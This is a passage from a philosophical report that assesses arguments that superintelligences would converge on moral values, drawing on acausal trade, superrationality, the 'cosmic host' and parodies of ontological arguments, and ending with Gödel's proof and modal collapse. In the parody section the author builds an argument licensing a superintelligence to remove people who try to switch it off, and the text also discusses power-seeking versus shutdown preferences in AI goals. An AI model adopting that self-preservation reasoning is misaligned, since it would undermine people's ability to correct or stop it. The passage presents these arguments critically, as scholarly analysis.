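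The step assumes that a strong agent would have gained, on average, by agreeing in advance to share. In the puzzle it would, because it risks $5 for a chance of $1,000,000. Sharing power need not bring such a gain. Suppose a paperclip-maker has an even chance of controlling 90% of the resources or 10%. Without sharing, it averages 50%. If the strong always share equally with the weak, it gets 50% for certain. A machine that values each additional paperclip equally has no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other. Humans usually have reason to prefer the certain half, because a second fortune adds less to a life than the first, but Alexander's argument is supposed to cover every superintelligence.

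Agreeing in advance can benefit both agents in other circumstances. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld (2017) describes two agents who will share control of a cake machine. One likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, the other has the opposite taste, and they don't yet know which flavour the machine makes. Each will be able to send itself one portion or send the other 1.2 portions. Suppose a portion is worth 2 to an agent who prefers that flavour and 1 to an agent who doesn't. If both keep their own cake, each can expect 1.5 on average. If they agree to send everything to whoever likes the flavour more, that agent gets 2.2 portions, worth 4.4, and each can expect 2.2 on average. Once they know the flavour, the agent who likes it less will wish it could back out. But the agreement raises both agents' expected value only because the cake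 goes to whoever enjoys it more. The other agent gets none, so the agreement hardly gives the two equal concern.

Step 6 also assumes that a strong member could have been a weak one. But in Alexander's multiverse, the relative strength of any two superintelligences is a mathematical fact that could not have been otherwise, like whether a particular forty-digit number is prime. A defender could answer that an agent might commit itself before working out its relative strength. This is coherent, but a mind able to calculate the contents of other universes may soon work that out.

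At the end, Alexander also changes whom the pact serves, from all the entities "willing to join the pact" to, in the next sentence, all the entities in the universe. Babies, animals and most humans cannot join. Alexander suggests that the pact would look after mortals anyway, because some members would have altruistic makers, mortals may one day build a new member, and mortals could hold a sort of provisional membership. These reasons depend on what the members happen to want or stand to gain, whereas a utilitarian thinks that a baby's suffering matters regardless.

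### Cooperation without a superentity

Oesterheld defends a more modest idea, based on an experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike receive the same letter. Anyone who answers C earns each of the others $2, and anyone who answers D earns $5 for themselves. If all answer D, they get $5 each, and if all answer C, they get $38 each. Nobody's answer affects anyone else's. But if they think alike, anyone who chooses C learns that the others have probably chosen it too. Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrationality*. When he tried a similar game on his friends, fourteen defected and six cooperated.

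The agents don't need to simulate each other, and they don't even need to be very similar. Oesterheld points out that if my cooperating makes each of a billion distant agents 1% more likely to cooperate, I should expect ten million more of them to do so. For the simplest case, in which all the agents' decisions match perfectly, he derives a rule. Suppose I can bring about b<sub>u</sub> units of what I value, or b<sub>other</sub> units for each of k other agents chosen at random. I should help them if

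k × b<sub>other</sub> > b<sub>u</sub>

A cooperating agent gives its own goals no priority over strangers' goals, because if it helps strangers, strangers elsewhere are helping it. Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their goals.

This sounds like Alexander's pact, yet Oesterheld accepts the orthogonality thesis. Cooperation gives agents more of what they already want, which may be horrible. He imagines twenty sadists playing Hofstadter's game, with hours in which to torture someone as the prizes. Their best strategy is to cooperate, which produces more torture than if they had all defected.

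Distant civilisations could also look for norms instead of trades. Each might ask which rules nearly everyone could accept, knowing that others were asking the same question, much as moral philosophers do. Respect for boundaries is a plausible candidate, since cells, households and countries all depend on them. Aliens, for example, might recognise that they should get our consent before visiting Earth. But even if most civilisations could discover such a norm, some machines might not obey it, just as humans regularly break good norms they have discovered.

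Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be distant civilisations, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. He says only that there "may be" cosmic norms, and allows that members of the host might be in conflict. A superintelligence would presumably follow such norms when doing so was prudent, but it might need moral motives of its own to follow them when the reasons were purely moral. He urges people to design any superintelligence to be a good cosmic citizen, advice that would be unnecessary if every superintelligence became one anyway.

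Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon who hopes that humans will become superhuman, goes further in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024) and replaces "cosmic host" with "God" in Bostrom's conclusions. This makes the host sound more united than required by Bostrom's definition, which a collection of warring superintelligences could also satisfy.

### Fear of an older mind

*The Alpha Omega Theorem*, an online essay from 2017 or earlier, offers machines a reason to behave well that doesn't depend on bargaining. It argues that a new superintelligence should consider that it is probably not the first. An older one, called Alpha Omega, has had a head start and may already dominate the universe or have created the simulation in which the new machine is running. Since Alpha Omega has let humans exist, it is presumably friendly towards them. Opposing it would be futile, so the new machine should be friendly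 to humans too.

This is the weakest of the proposals, because it concerns only how the newcomer behaves. A paperclip-maker would still want paperclips but would be afraid to kill people for them. The fear might not last, either. One commenter pointed out that if Alpha Omega were billions of years away, a machine that wanted suffering could create a great deal of it in the meantime and consider it worth the punishment.

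Another commenter objected that the argument permits any conduct, because it could defend anything that already happens. If Alpha Omega dominates the universe, the universe already suits it, or it would have stepped in. Humans exist, so Alpha Omega must want them to, and we should not kill them. But humans are also miserable, so it must want that too, and we should not make them happy.

The essay's author replied that the direction of change shows what Alpha Omega wants, and that human life has been getting better. But the number of animals in factory farms has also been growing, so anyone who treats trends as evidence of what Alpha Omega wants has to explain why only the good ones count. The author also suggested that present suffering may be a necessary evil. This is a traditional answer to the problem of evil, which the essay had claimed to avoid by not making Alpha Omega omnipotent. When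 the author returned to the idea in *Why there is hope for an alignment solution* (2024), a reader worried that Alpha Omega might want humans to go extinct as the dinosaurs did.

### Which universes exist, and how much?

Tegmark's multiverse theory is controversial, and it may remove the reason to trade. Oesterheld notes that if everything possible happens in some universe whatever anyone does, no action seems better than another. A paperclip-maker that joins the pact does not change which universes exist. Alexander could reply that universes exist to different degrees, so a trade might still put more paperclips in the universes that count for more.

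That reply requires a correct way of weighting universes. Tegmark's followers usually measure a universe's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it, with each extra bit halving the weight. Suppose the paperclip-maker's universe needs 10 bits and the thumbtack-maker's needs 12. The first then counts four times as much, so other things being equal, the paperclip-maker has 80% of the bargaining power. In another programming language, the lengths might be reversed, and the paperclip-maker's share would fall to 20%. Switching languages provably changes every length by at most some fixed amount, but that amount can be large enough to reverse such a comparison. Two superintelligences that preferred different languages would therefore disagree about how much bargaining power each had, without either making a mathematical mistake.

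Oesterheld avoids most of this trouble by relying on more ordinary physics. Cooperation between similar agents needs only a universe big enough to contain very many of them, and he cites Tegmark's remark that an infinite space is the simplest and most popular model. He concedes that infinities complicate the calculations but expects the main conclusions to hold. This premise has more evidence behind it than Alexander's, but it does not establish a necessary being. Space might have been small, with nobody in it to cooperate, so a pact that depends on its size is not logically necessary.

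### Could they predict each other?

Curtis Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues that Alexander's superintelligences could not trade, however good their simulations were. If the simulations are perfect, the argument runs:

1. A perfect simulation of a universe is qualitatively identical to a real universe.
2. Real universes cannot communicate with each other.
3. So a superintelligence cannot communicate with its own perfect simulation.
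4. Acausal trade requires it to observe the simulation.
5. So acausal trade through perfect simulations is impossible.

The third step does not follow. Alexander's universes cannot communicate because nothing connects them, whereas a simulation runs on a computer that its owner can inspect. I can find out what a calculator on Mars shows for 17 × 23 by using an identical calculator here, without a signal from Mars, and it makes no difference that the two calculators are exactly alike.

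Heinen's case against imperfect simulations is better. Small errors would grow over time, and nobody could detect them without seeing the other universe. A simple superintelligence would also struggle to simulate a more complicated one. The superintelligences could avoid this by agreeing to limit their complexity, but without communication they could reach that agreement only through the kind of trade the agreement was supposed to make possible.

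This counts against Alexander's description, in which superintelligences know what is in other universes at every moment. But traders need to predict only each other's decisions. I can be confident that a shopkeeper will accept the full price for a loaf without knowing what she had for breakfast. Heinen also objects that nobody knows whether consciousness is mathematical. That is a serious problem for the idea of copying people's minds after death, but not for the pact, since one can predict a machine's decisions without knowing whether it feels anything.

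Prediction would be hardest between minds that have little in common. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique of Bostrom from early 2026, points out that very different civilisations might use different decision theories, which would make their models of each other unreliable and leave little correlation between their choices. Oesterheld's reasoning would then recommend less cooperation. At best, this suggests clusters of similar minds helping each other, not one pact that includes everybody.

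### Would everyone join?

Alexander says that joining always benefits an agent, but Oesterheld lists conditions that must hold before an agent can gain. The agent must care about the state of the world, including places it will never reach, and not just about its own actions or feelings. Others must be able to find out what it wants and have the power to provide it. There must also be some arrangement that leaves everyone better off.

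The machine that wants to count the sand on Boracay fails the second condition, because nothing that happens in another universe will get that sand counted. Bostrom mentions a subtler case, in which two machines both want "high reward" but each means its *own* reward. They do not share a goal, and neither gains when someone rewards the other.

Equal weights may also disadvantage stronger members. In Oesterheld's example, a millionaire who agrees to count a beggar's wishes equally spends half her resources on them and gets little back. Oesterheld therefore prefers a compromise in which everyone gains equally, perhaps adjusted for how much each contributes. But there is no agreed way to compare gains between agents. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 changes none of its choices, yet in a simple sum it gives that agent a hundred times the influence. So "total utility" is not well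 defined until the members choose a scale for each agent's utilities.

They would have to make the same choice without consulting each other. Bostrom's examples of possible voting rules include one vote per person, one per civilisation and one per joule of available energy, and each would suit different members. Even identical agents with identical interests can fail to coordinate. Oesterheld adapts another of Hofstadter's puzzles, in which twenty people each win a billion dollars by replying to a letter, but only if exactly five of them reply. With nothing to tell them apart, the best they can do is each reply with probability ¼, and that succeeds only about 20% of the time. Superintelligences that settled on different voting rules might form several pacts, or none. (A pact among agents with reversed values is another possibility.)

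### Shared values or a shared policy?

Suppose they overcome all this and form a single pact. Whether their values have converged depends on why they keep to it. Oesterheld compares a superrational agent to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves in every respect like a devout Catholic because the alternative is dangerous. The egoist has adopted a policy and would drop it as soon as it stopped being useful. Oesterheld's agents take on a new goal "only because it benefits their current utility function". If the members of the pact are doing the same, the paperclip-maker among them still has paperclips as its final goal.

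Alexander could give a stronger answer, because his superintelligences rewrite themselves. Afterwards none of them wants only paperclips, so the new values are final goals and not a pretence. Bostrom's exception for agents that change their goals to get a deal covers this case. But the weak orthogonality thesis holds if even one superintelligence with a worthless final goal is possible, and the paperclip-maker was one when it decided to join the deal. By Alexander's account, it already controlled a universe and could model many others. His argument depends on such minds, because superintelligences that all wanted the same thing from the start would have no reason to bargain over their values.

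## Can the same reasoning prove the opposite?

Alexander used the logic of cooperation to argue that superintelligences would end up moral. Oesterheld applied much the same logic to sadists and concluded that cooperation would lead to more torture. If a kind of reasoning supports opposite conclusions equally well, it gives little reason to believe either. Critics have made this complaint about ontological arguments since the eleventh century, usually by constructing a parody.

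### What a parody can show

Suppose someone argues that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. A listener can reply that, by the same reasoning, ghosts don't exist, because nobody has proved that they do. The reply shows that the argument gives no reason to believe in ghosts, though it doesn't settle whether they exist.

A parody copies the form of an argument, so either both are valid or neither is. If both are valid, anyone who accepts only the original has to find a premise in it that is more believable than its counterpart in the parody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument's intended audience must see the difference too, since a premise that only believers find attractive won't persuade an atheist.

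Critics who offer a parody don't have to say which premise is false. If they know which one is, they should say so, because a parody would then add little. Parodies are most useful when an argument seems wrong but nobody can find the mistake, which often happens when the argument relies on a vague idea such as "greatness".

Lancaster-Thomas (2020), in *An Exploration of the Evil-god Challenge*, compares an argument's premises to cards on a table. The critic makes a parody by turning some of them over, and each card turned makes the parody less like the original. Changing even one premise can ruin the parody if the new premise has much less support than the old one. But if the support is about equal, the defender has to explain why anyone should prefer the original.

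### Gaunilo's island

Gaunilo replied to Anselm by swapping God for an island:

1. When the fool hears the words "the island than which no greater island can be conceived", he understands them.
2. Whatever someone understands exists in the understanding.
3. So this island exists in the understanding.
4. If it exists in the understanding, one can conceive of it as existing in reality too.
5. Existing in reality makes it greater than existing in the understanding alone would.
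6. Nobody can conceive of a greater island.
7. So this island exists in reality.

Nobody thinks this proves that a perfect island exists. Anselm's defenders can't reject step 2, because his own argument contains the same words, so they have to find a difference between the two arguments somewhere else.

Plantinga argued that the phrase "greatest conceivable island" makes no sense, because however good an island is, more palm trees would improve it. Knowledge is different because it has a maximum, which is knowing everything.

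The Encyclopedia gives three answers. Extra palm trees eventually overcrowd an island and make it worse. An island's greatness also depends on the balance between its attractions, and for all we know some balance is the best possible. Finally, even if no island could be the greatest, the fool could still understand the words, just as people understand "the largest prime number" well enough to prove that there isn't one.

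A critic can also replace the island with something that clearly has a maximum, such as a test score. Suppose a test has a maximum score of 100 and nobody has ever achieved it. The greatest conceivable score is 100, and by Anselm's reasoning a score is greater if it is real, so somebody must have achieved it. Plantinga's point about palm trees doesn't answer this version.

### The modal argument in reverse

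Plantinga's own argument has a parody that doesn't even change the subject:

1. It is possible that God does not exist.
2. Necessarily, if God exists, then God exists necessarily.
3. Suppose that it is also possible that God exists.
4. Then, by step 2 and the S5 rule, God exists in every possible world.
5. But by step 1, there is a possible world without God.
6. So the supposition in step 3 is false, and God's existence is impossible.

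This argument keeps Plantinga's second premise and his logic, and changes only the possibility premise. If the second premise is true, God exists either in every possible world or in none, so exactly one of the two possibility premises is true. Someone who accepts both as harmless is therefore wrong about one, and needs an independent reason to choose between them. Philosophers call such a reason a *symmetry breaker*.

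Gottfried Leibniz, writing in the early eighteenth century, argued that a single being could have all perfections. He thought that perfections are simple qualities, which nobody can analyse into parts, so nobody could ever demonstrate a conflict between two of them. But two perfections may conflict even if nobody can demonstrate it, just as a forty-digit number may have factors that nobody has found.

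Even a successful symmetry breaker can create a problem for the argument it supports. The Encyclopedia notes that many proposed symmetry breakers rely on observation, so an argument that uses them is no longer a priori. Others rely on reason alone but amount to new ontological arguments, which would make the old one largely unnecessary.

### An all-powerful villain

Law (2010), in *The evil-god challenge*, asks believers to consider a god who is all-powerful, all-knowing and completely evil. Most people dismiss the idea at once, and Law thinks this is because the world contains too much good. But if that good counts against an evil god, the evil in the world should count just as heavily against a good one. The challenge is to explain why belief in a good god is significantly more reasonable than belief in an evil one.

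Believers usually answer the problem of evil with *theodicies*, explanations of why a good god would allow it. Collins (2018), in *The evil-god challenge*, a paper that extends Law's, reports some of his reversed theodicies and adds others, including the last one here:

| Why a good god allows evil | Why an evil god allows good |
|---|---|
| Free will makes virtue possible, though some people choose vice. | Free will makes vice possible, though some people choose virtue. |
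| Suffering helps people to grow. | Happiness gives people something to lose, and the loss makes them despair. |
| Heaven will make up for the suffering. | Hell will make up for the happiness. |
| God has reasons that we cannot understand. | So does the evil god. |
| Suffering tests people's faith. | Good things make it irrational to believe in an evil god, and he wants people to believe irrationally. |

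Collins thinks the test of faith actually works better in reverse, because valuing irrational belief suits an evil god more than a good one.

Page and Baker-Hytch argue in *Meeting the evil god challenge* that the challenge needs three symmetries, and that all three fail. *Intrinsic symmetry* means that the idea of an evil god is about as plausible and coherent in itself as the idea of a good one. *Natural theology symmetry* means that the evidence for a god supports both about equally. *Theodicy symmetry* means that the reversed theodicies are about as good as the originals.

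One test of theodicy symmetry uses an imagined world where everyone endures constant torture and nobody has free will. Everyone asked would rather live in a mixed world, with freedom and both good and bad. An evil god who wanted the worst for people would therefore have made the torture world. But when people compare the mixed world with one of constant bliss and no freedom, many hesitate. So our mixed world is stronger evidence against an evil god than against a good one.

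Collins argued that an evil god might want people to be free because freely chosen evil is worse than evil that people cannot help. He cited Primo Levi's judgement that the Nazis' "most demonic crime" was forcing prisoners at Auschwitz to help run the camp, because this shifted some of the guilt onto the victims. Page and Baker-Hytch doubt that a god who accepted less suffering in return for more guilt would be perfectly evil. But asking people where they would rather live measures only how bad a world is for its inhabitants, and the dispute is about whether an evil god would care about anything else.

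In natural theology, Page and Baker-Hytch argue that goodness tends to share itself, so a good god would very likely create conscious beings. A completely evil being might hate everything, including itself, and prefer to be alone. But they admit that it might also want victims, so this is a rather speculative basis for an asymmetry between the two.

Page and Baker-Hytch's case against intrinsic symmetry is stronger. Several theories of what goodness is would make an evil god impossible. If there is a 40% chance that at least one of them is true, the probability of an evil god can be at most 60%, and these theories put no such limit on a good god. Law had already argued that, even setting impossibility aside, we would reject an evil god because of the good in the world. But when Page and Baker-Hytch informally surveyed about 60 theist philosophers, only three gave that as their main reason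 for rejecting an evil god.

### Is evil only a lack of good?

One of these theories is the *privation* view, on which evil is the lack of a good that ought to be present. Blindness is an evil in a human being, but lacking wings is not. If this view is right, evil always depends on something good, so nothing could be both wholly evil and the ultimate source of everything else.

Augustine supported the view by pointing out that a disease doesn't go somewhere else when a doctor cures it. It stops existing, so he concluded that it was only an absence of health. Collins replies that health doesn't go anywhere either when someone falls ill, so by the same reasoning health is only an absence of disease.

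Page and Baker-Hytch rely on a better argument. A good cake and a good assassin each meet the standards for things of their kind, but they share no quality that we could call goodness. A bad cake or a bad assassin falls short of those standards. Badness is therefore a kind of failure, and we can't understand it without the standard. This argument is hard to reverse, because nobody can define a "bad" cake as one that does everything a cake should.

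Collins's later paper, *The privation theory of evil and the evil-God challenge* (2024), examines about a dozen arguments for the view and finds that most can be reversed into equally plausible arguments for the opposite. He concedes that the argument from standards, which the philosopher David Oderberg has developed furthest, may be an exception, but he raises two other objections to it. First, pain seems to be bad in itself, and it is a feeling, not the absence of one. Second, the argument allows for creatures whose nature is to harm and corrupt. A demon that did this superbly would be a good demon, but calling it good would not make us any better off.

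Pain is the usual counterexample, and according to *On the Privation Theory of Evil*, much of the literature is about whether the view can survive it. Luke (2025), in *Ordinatio Boni*, defends a version of the view while granting that it faces serious challenges. Arthur Schopenhauer held nearly the reverse view, that happiness is only the end of pain. He observed that we notice where a shoe pinches but not the health of the rest of the body. Collins can't find an obvious way to reverse this argument either.

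The demon matters most for machines. A machine whose function is to make paperclips doesn't lack anything it ought to have when it turns everybody into paperclips, so the privation view gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to be good.

### A pact of opposites

Convergence arguments can be parodied too. Some replies in earlier sections are close to parodies, such as Sharadin's argument that almost any goal gives Brett a reason to eat people. The parodies below are this report's own, made for comparison. The test for each is whether a defender of the original argument can reject the changed premise for a reason that would also convince someone who doubts the original conclusion. The parodies start with arguments from acausal trade, which resist parody least, and end with the family of arguments that resists it most.

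Convergence claims are conditional, so "every superintelligence is good" and "every superintelligence is wicked" contradict each other only if a superintelligence is possible, which most people on both sides accept.

Alexander's pact is easy to turn round:

1. Every universe that mathematics allows exists.
2. In many of them, a superintelligence takes complete control.
3. For each of these minds, another wants exactly the reverse. If one gives an outcome the value U, its opposite gives it −U.
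4. All of them join one pact, which maximises the total utility of its members.
5. So whatever one member contributes to the total, its opposite cancels or outweighs.

If a mind has weight w in the pact and its opposite has weight v, together they contribute

wU + v(−U) = (w − v)U

If minds with utility U and reversed minds with utility −U have equal weight, their weighted total is zero whatever happens, so a pact made up entirely of such pairs would rank a paradise and a torture chamber equally. If the reversed minds have 60% of the weight and the others 40%, the total is −0.2U, and carrying out the pact means minimizing what the others value.

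Only the third premise is new, and it's hard for Alexander to reject, because he already believes in every universe that mathematics allows. Simplicity doesn't favour either member of a pair by much, because a program that computes −U is little more than a program for U with a minus sign added, and which of the two is shorter may depend on the programming language.

The best reply is that exact opposites have nothing to trade. Whatever pleases one displeases the other by the same amount, so no bargain would benefit both. This reason is independent because it concerns bargaining and assumes nothing about which values are good. But it also refutes Alexander's claim that joining the pact is always beneficial. The reversed minds could form a pact of their own, and then superintelligences would have no single set of values to agree on.

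A defender might say instead that reversed minds are rare. A species probably has to care for its young and cooperate before it can build a superintelligence, so it would tend to build minds that value life. This may well be true, but it's a claim about evolution, so the argument would then depend on evidence. The parody doesn't apply to Oesterheld's more modest proposal, because he never says that cooperating agents must have good values.

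### A licence instead of a right

Gewirth's argument begins with an agent who needs freedom and well-being, and concludes that every agent has a right to them. The parody accepts his first four steps, which end with the agent holding that she must have her freedom and well-being, and then goes a different way:

5. So I may do whatever is needed to keep my freedom and well-being, including removing anyone who threatens them.
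6. My ground for claiming this licence is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent has the same licence.

This is consistent. A chess player thinks that she and her opponent are each allowed to attack the other's king. But a superintelligence that accepted the conclusion could remove people who threatened to switch it off, while admitting that they were entitled to try.

Gewirth argued that an agent claims a right to freedom because it can't accept being left without it, and he would reject the parody's fifth step for the same reason. But that reason works only if refusing to accept something means judging it wrong, not merely fighting it. Anyone who doubted Gewirth's own fifth step has no new reason to prefer it to the parody's, which may even be easier to believe because it makes no demands on other people.

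A crude parody of Smith's argument from the ideal agent fails, but a subtler one does better. The crude one defines an ideal agent as one that knows everything, gets whatever it wants, and wants paperclips. Smith's rule is that we have reason to do what our ideal counterparts would want us to do, so everybody has a reason to make paperclips. Smith has a good answer that doesn't assume his conclusion. He can say that he argued for the desires he put into the ideal on the grounds that they protect an agent's powers, which a desire for paperclips doesn't do.

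The subtler parody copies the reasoning about protection. An ideal agent has to keep its powers even under different circumstances. Other agents could deceive or obstruct it, so it would be safest if none were strong enough to do so. An ideal agent therefore wants all the others to be weak. By the same rule, every agent has a reason to weaken everyone else.

Smith would say that even an ideal agent may one day need strong friends. This would worry a person more than it would worry a superintelligence that could build its own helpers. He could also say that agents can't all be stronger than one another, so the parody doesn't describe an ideal that everyone could meet. This reply is better, but it assumes that an ideal for one agent must also be an ideal for all of them together. That is close to the impartiality that Bukoski accused Smith of assuming, and a doubter would want an argument for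 it.

### Drawn to the bad

The argument from moral knowledge needs only one changed premise:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Judging that an act is bad entails being motivated to do it.
4. Nothing else the superintelligence wants outweighs this motive.
5. So the superintelligence does what is bad.

The parody's third premise sounds perverse, and internalists can explain why. If judging an act wrong necessarily brings some motivation to avoid it, then a mind that felt only attraction to the act would not be judging it wrong. Philosophers have defended internalism for reasons unrelated to machines, such as how people use moral words, so it is a symmetry breaker for those who hold it. Externalists can also reject the parody's third premise, but they have no symmetry breaker, because on their view the original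 argument fails at the same step.

Another reply doesn't assume internalism. If explorers met a people with a word for the acts they praise, seek out and teach to their children, the explorers would translate it as "good", even if some of the acts shocked them. Likewise, a mind that was always drawn to what it called "bad" probably wouldn't mean what we mean by the word. This is persuasive about translation, but the mind would be just as dangerous whichever word we used.

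Theists have looked for stronger reasons why an all-knowing being could not be evil. Page and Baker-Hytch mention the thesis that nobody can want something, all things considered, without judging it to be good. If so, a being that was never wrong about goodness would never want anything bad. They also call this thesis internalism, but it infers judging from wanting, while ordinary internalism infers wanting from judging. It also rules out more than ordinary internalism, which allows an evil god with a faint wish to do good and a much stronger wish to do harm. But people often seem to want things they know are bad, especially out of spite.

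Lancaster-Thomas discusses two other attempts. Christopher Weaver argues that moral duties give every agent reasons to act, and that those reasons could always motivate the agent. An evil god could therefore want to do its duty, and in a possible world where it did, it would not be wholly evil. If this works, no god is evil in every possible world. But a god who could have been better might still be wicked in this one, so we can infer little from the argument about how a particular machine would behave.

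Keith Ward argues that an all-knowing being must know exactly how suffering feels, so it shares the suffering and wouldn't cause pain that it would have to feel itself. Lancaster-Thomas replies that such a being would also have to share a murderer's desire to kill. A sadist might enjoy cruelty more for understanding it so well. And if a good god felt all our pain and could stop it, we should expect no pain. The argument is even weaker for a superintelligence, which could predict what pain would make people say and do without feeling any itself.

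The argument from moral knowledge is still harder to parody than the argument from agency, because internalism has wide support among people with no stake in the conclusion, while Gewirth's fifth step is widely doubted. But an indifferent mind, rather than one that loves evil, would be enough for critics to stop the original argument, and the explorers' reply doesn't count against an indifferent mind.

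### Goals that favour the off switch

In the left-or-right example, going left led to A, where the agent was off, and going right led to a choice of B, C or D. Going right was best for three quarters of random goals.

For the parody, draw the rewards evenly between 0 and 1 as before, then add ½ to the reward for A. Half the time, A's own draw is above ½, so its total is above 1 and nothing can beat it. Otherwise its total t lies between ½ and 1, and it beats the other three with probability t³. So

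P(A is best) = ½ + ∫ t³ dt (from ½ to 1) = 32/64 + 15/64 = 47/64

or about 73%. Nearly three quarters of these goals favour shutdown, and the same reasoning now suggests that advanced minds would typically want to be off.

A defender of the original argument can object to the bonus on the grounds that, if we know nothing about where an agent's goals come from, we have no reason to favour A over B and should treat them alike. This principle is independent of the conclusion, because it doesn't mention power or survival. But it applies only as long as we know nothing about where the goals come from. If engineers trained a machine to accept being switched off, we would have a reason to include a bonus, and its size should depend on how well the training worked. The defender therefore needs evidence about real machines to win this dispute.

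Tarsney's narrower result, that an agent with some preference between outcomes will choose a position that is stronger in every direction, is much harder to parody. The parody would need an agent that chose the weaker position because it disliked strength in itself, whatever the outcome. Such agents may exist, and people may even build one, but they don't contradict a theorem about agents that care only about outcomes.

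## What is modal collapse, and what causes it?

A parody can show that an argument fails without showing which premise is false. Modal collapse is a different complaint. The critic grants every premise, follows the logic a little further, and arrives at something very hard to believe. In 1987 the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel did this to Kurt Gödel's argument for God. Gödel's premises turn out to imply, for every proposition p, that

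p → □p

so whatever is true is necessarily true. If it rained in Bergen this morning, it could not have stayed dry. Necessary truths are true anyway, so "true" and "necessarily true" would apply to exactly the same propositions, and the difference between them would collapse.

### Five axioms

Gödel worked on his ontological argument for decades. In spring 1970 he asked the logician Dana Scott to look after some papers in confidence, including a brief sketch of the proof. Scott mentioned it without permission in a seminar at Princeton, as an amusing application of logic, and word soon got out. *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) reports that Scott is still embarrassed about this. Scott had also changed the argument slightly, and critics usually start from his version.

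Its only undefined term is "positive", which applies to the properties that a perfect being should have. With P for "is positive", G for "is Godlike" and NE for "has necessary existence", the axioms are:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Of a property and its opposite, exactly one is positive. | P(¬φ) ↔ ¬P(φ) |
| 2 | Whatever a positive property necessarily entails is positive. | (P(φ) ∧ □∀x(φ(x) → ψ(x))) → P(ψ) |
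| 3 | Being Godlike is positive. | P(G) |
| 4 (rigidity) | A positive property is necessarily positive. | P(φ) → □P(φ) |
| 5 | Necessary existence is positive. | P(NE) |

A being is *Godlike* if it has every positive property. An *essence* of a thing is a property that it has and that necessarily entails all its properties. A thing has *necessary existence* if each of its essences belongs to something in every possible world. In symbols:

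G(x) ≡ ∀φ(P(φ) → φ(x))

φ ess x ≡ φ(x) ∧ ∀ψ(ψ(x) → □∀y(φ(y) → ψ(y)))

NE(x) ≡ ∀φ(φ ess x → □∃y φ(y))

The proof that God exists then goes as follows:

1. For any positive property, there could be something that has it. An impossible property would trivially entail everything, including its own opposite, so by axiom 2 both would be positive, which axiom 1 forbids.
2. Being Godlike is positive, so there could be a Godlike being.
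3. All of a Godlike being's properties are positive. If it had one that wasn't, the opposite would be positive by axiom 1, and the being would have to have that too.
4. By rigidity, these properties are positive in every possible world, so any Godlike being in any world has them. Being Godlike is therefore an essence of a Godlike being.
5. By axiom 5, a Godlike being has necessary existence. So if there is a Godlike being in some possible world, the S5 rule implies that there is one in every possible world.
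6. By step 2 there is one in some possible world, so there is one in all of them.

The first two steps are meant to prove the possibility premise, which Plantinga has to assume. But someone who suspects that the perfections conflict with one another can still raise the same doubt about axiom 3.

Scott added the requirement that a thing must have its essence, and without it the axioms contradict each other. A property that nothing could have entails every property, so it would count as an essence of everything. Nothing could then have necessary existence, because that would require something to have the impossible property. But necessary existence is positive by axiom 5, so by step 1 something could have it. Leo-II, an automated theorem prover, found this contradiction decades later. Scott had avoided it unknowingly, adding the requirement only because it seemed natural.

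### From God to the weather

Sobel's derivation needs only one more ingredient, a rather odd kind of property. If it rained in Bergen this morning, then everything that exists has the property of *being such that it rained in Bergen this morning*. Your left shoe has it, and so does the planet Saturn. With p for "it rained in Bergen this morning", the derivation runs:

1. Suppose that p is true.
2. There is a Godlike being, and like everything else it has the property of being such that p.
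3. Being Godlike is an essence of this being, so it entails every property the being has, including this one. In every possible world, then, if there is a Godlike being, p is true: □∀y(G(y) → p).
4. In every possible world there is a Godlike being: □∃y G(y).
5. So p is true in every possible world: □p.

The same argument applies to any other truth, not just the rain. Many philosophers think this result refutes the axioms, since it would mean that nothing could have gone differently.

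Gödel may have welcomed modal collapse as a consequence of his theory. Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller (2026), in *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse*, cite a note in which he rejects assuming the collapse at the outset as an inferior way to proceed, and writes that it "should follow first from the existence of God". But a philosopher who is sure that some things could have been otherwise still has a reason to reject one of the axioms.

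Modal collapse comes partly from Gödel's definition of necessary existence. As *Sobel on Gödel's Ontological Proof* points out, this definition is much stronger than existing in every possible world, because a thing with even one contingent property doesn't satisfy it. For example, the number 8 presumably exists in every possible world, and it is also the number of planets in the solar system. An essence of 8 would have to entail both being 8 and numbering the planets. In a world with nine planets, nothing has both properties, so 8 lacks necessary existence in Gödel's sense. Axiom 5 therefore implies that a Godlike being has no contingent properties. If "being such that it rained" counts as one of its properties, the rain can't be contingent either.

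Using a weaker logic does little to avoid the collapse. Benzmüller and Scott confirmed by computer that the proof doesn't need all of S5, only the principle that whatever is true is necessarily possible. Without that principle, in the weakest standard modal logic, Scott's axioms no longer imply the collapse, but they no longer imply that God necessarily exists either. Gödel's own text replaces axiom 3 with an axiom about combining positive properties, and a footnote extends it to any number of them. In *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), Benzmüller proves that on the broadest reading of this footnote, both God's existence and the collapse follow even in the weakest logic. He considers this proof too quick to be convincing, since it relies on a "combination" of no properties.

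### Anderson's and Fitting's repairs

C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting each changed Gödel's premises so that God's necessary existence still follows but modal collapse doesn't. *Computer-Supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019) confirms by computer that both succeed.

Anderson keeps only half of axiom 1. A property and its opposite still can't both be positive, but now it may be that neither is. Being such that it rained in Bergen can therefore be neutral. The old proof of God's existence fails without the other half of the axiom, so Anderson also changes two definitions. In the summary by Oppy (1996), in *Godelian Ontological Arguments*, a being is Godlike if its essential properties are the positive ones and no others, and an essence entails only the properties that a thing has necessarily. Sobel's third step then fails, because God is such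 that it rained in Bergen but doesn't have that property necessarily, so being Godlike doesn't entail it.

Anderson's change seems reasonable, because he gives up the idea that every property is either a perfection or the opposite of one, which few people would have believed without the axiom. However, his new definition of "Godlike" also requires that a Godlike being have no property necessarily unless that property is positive.

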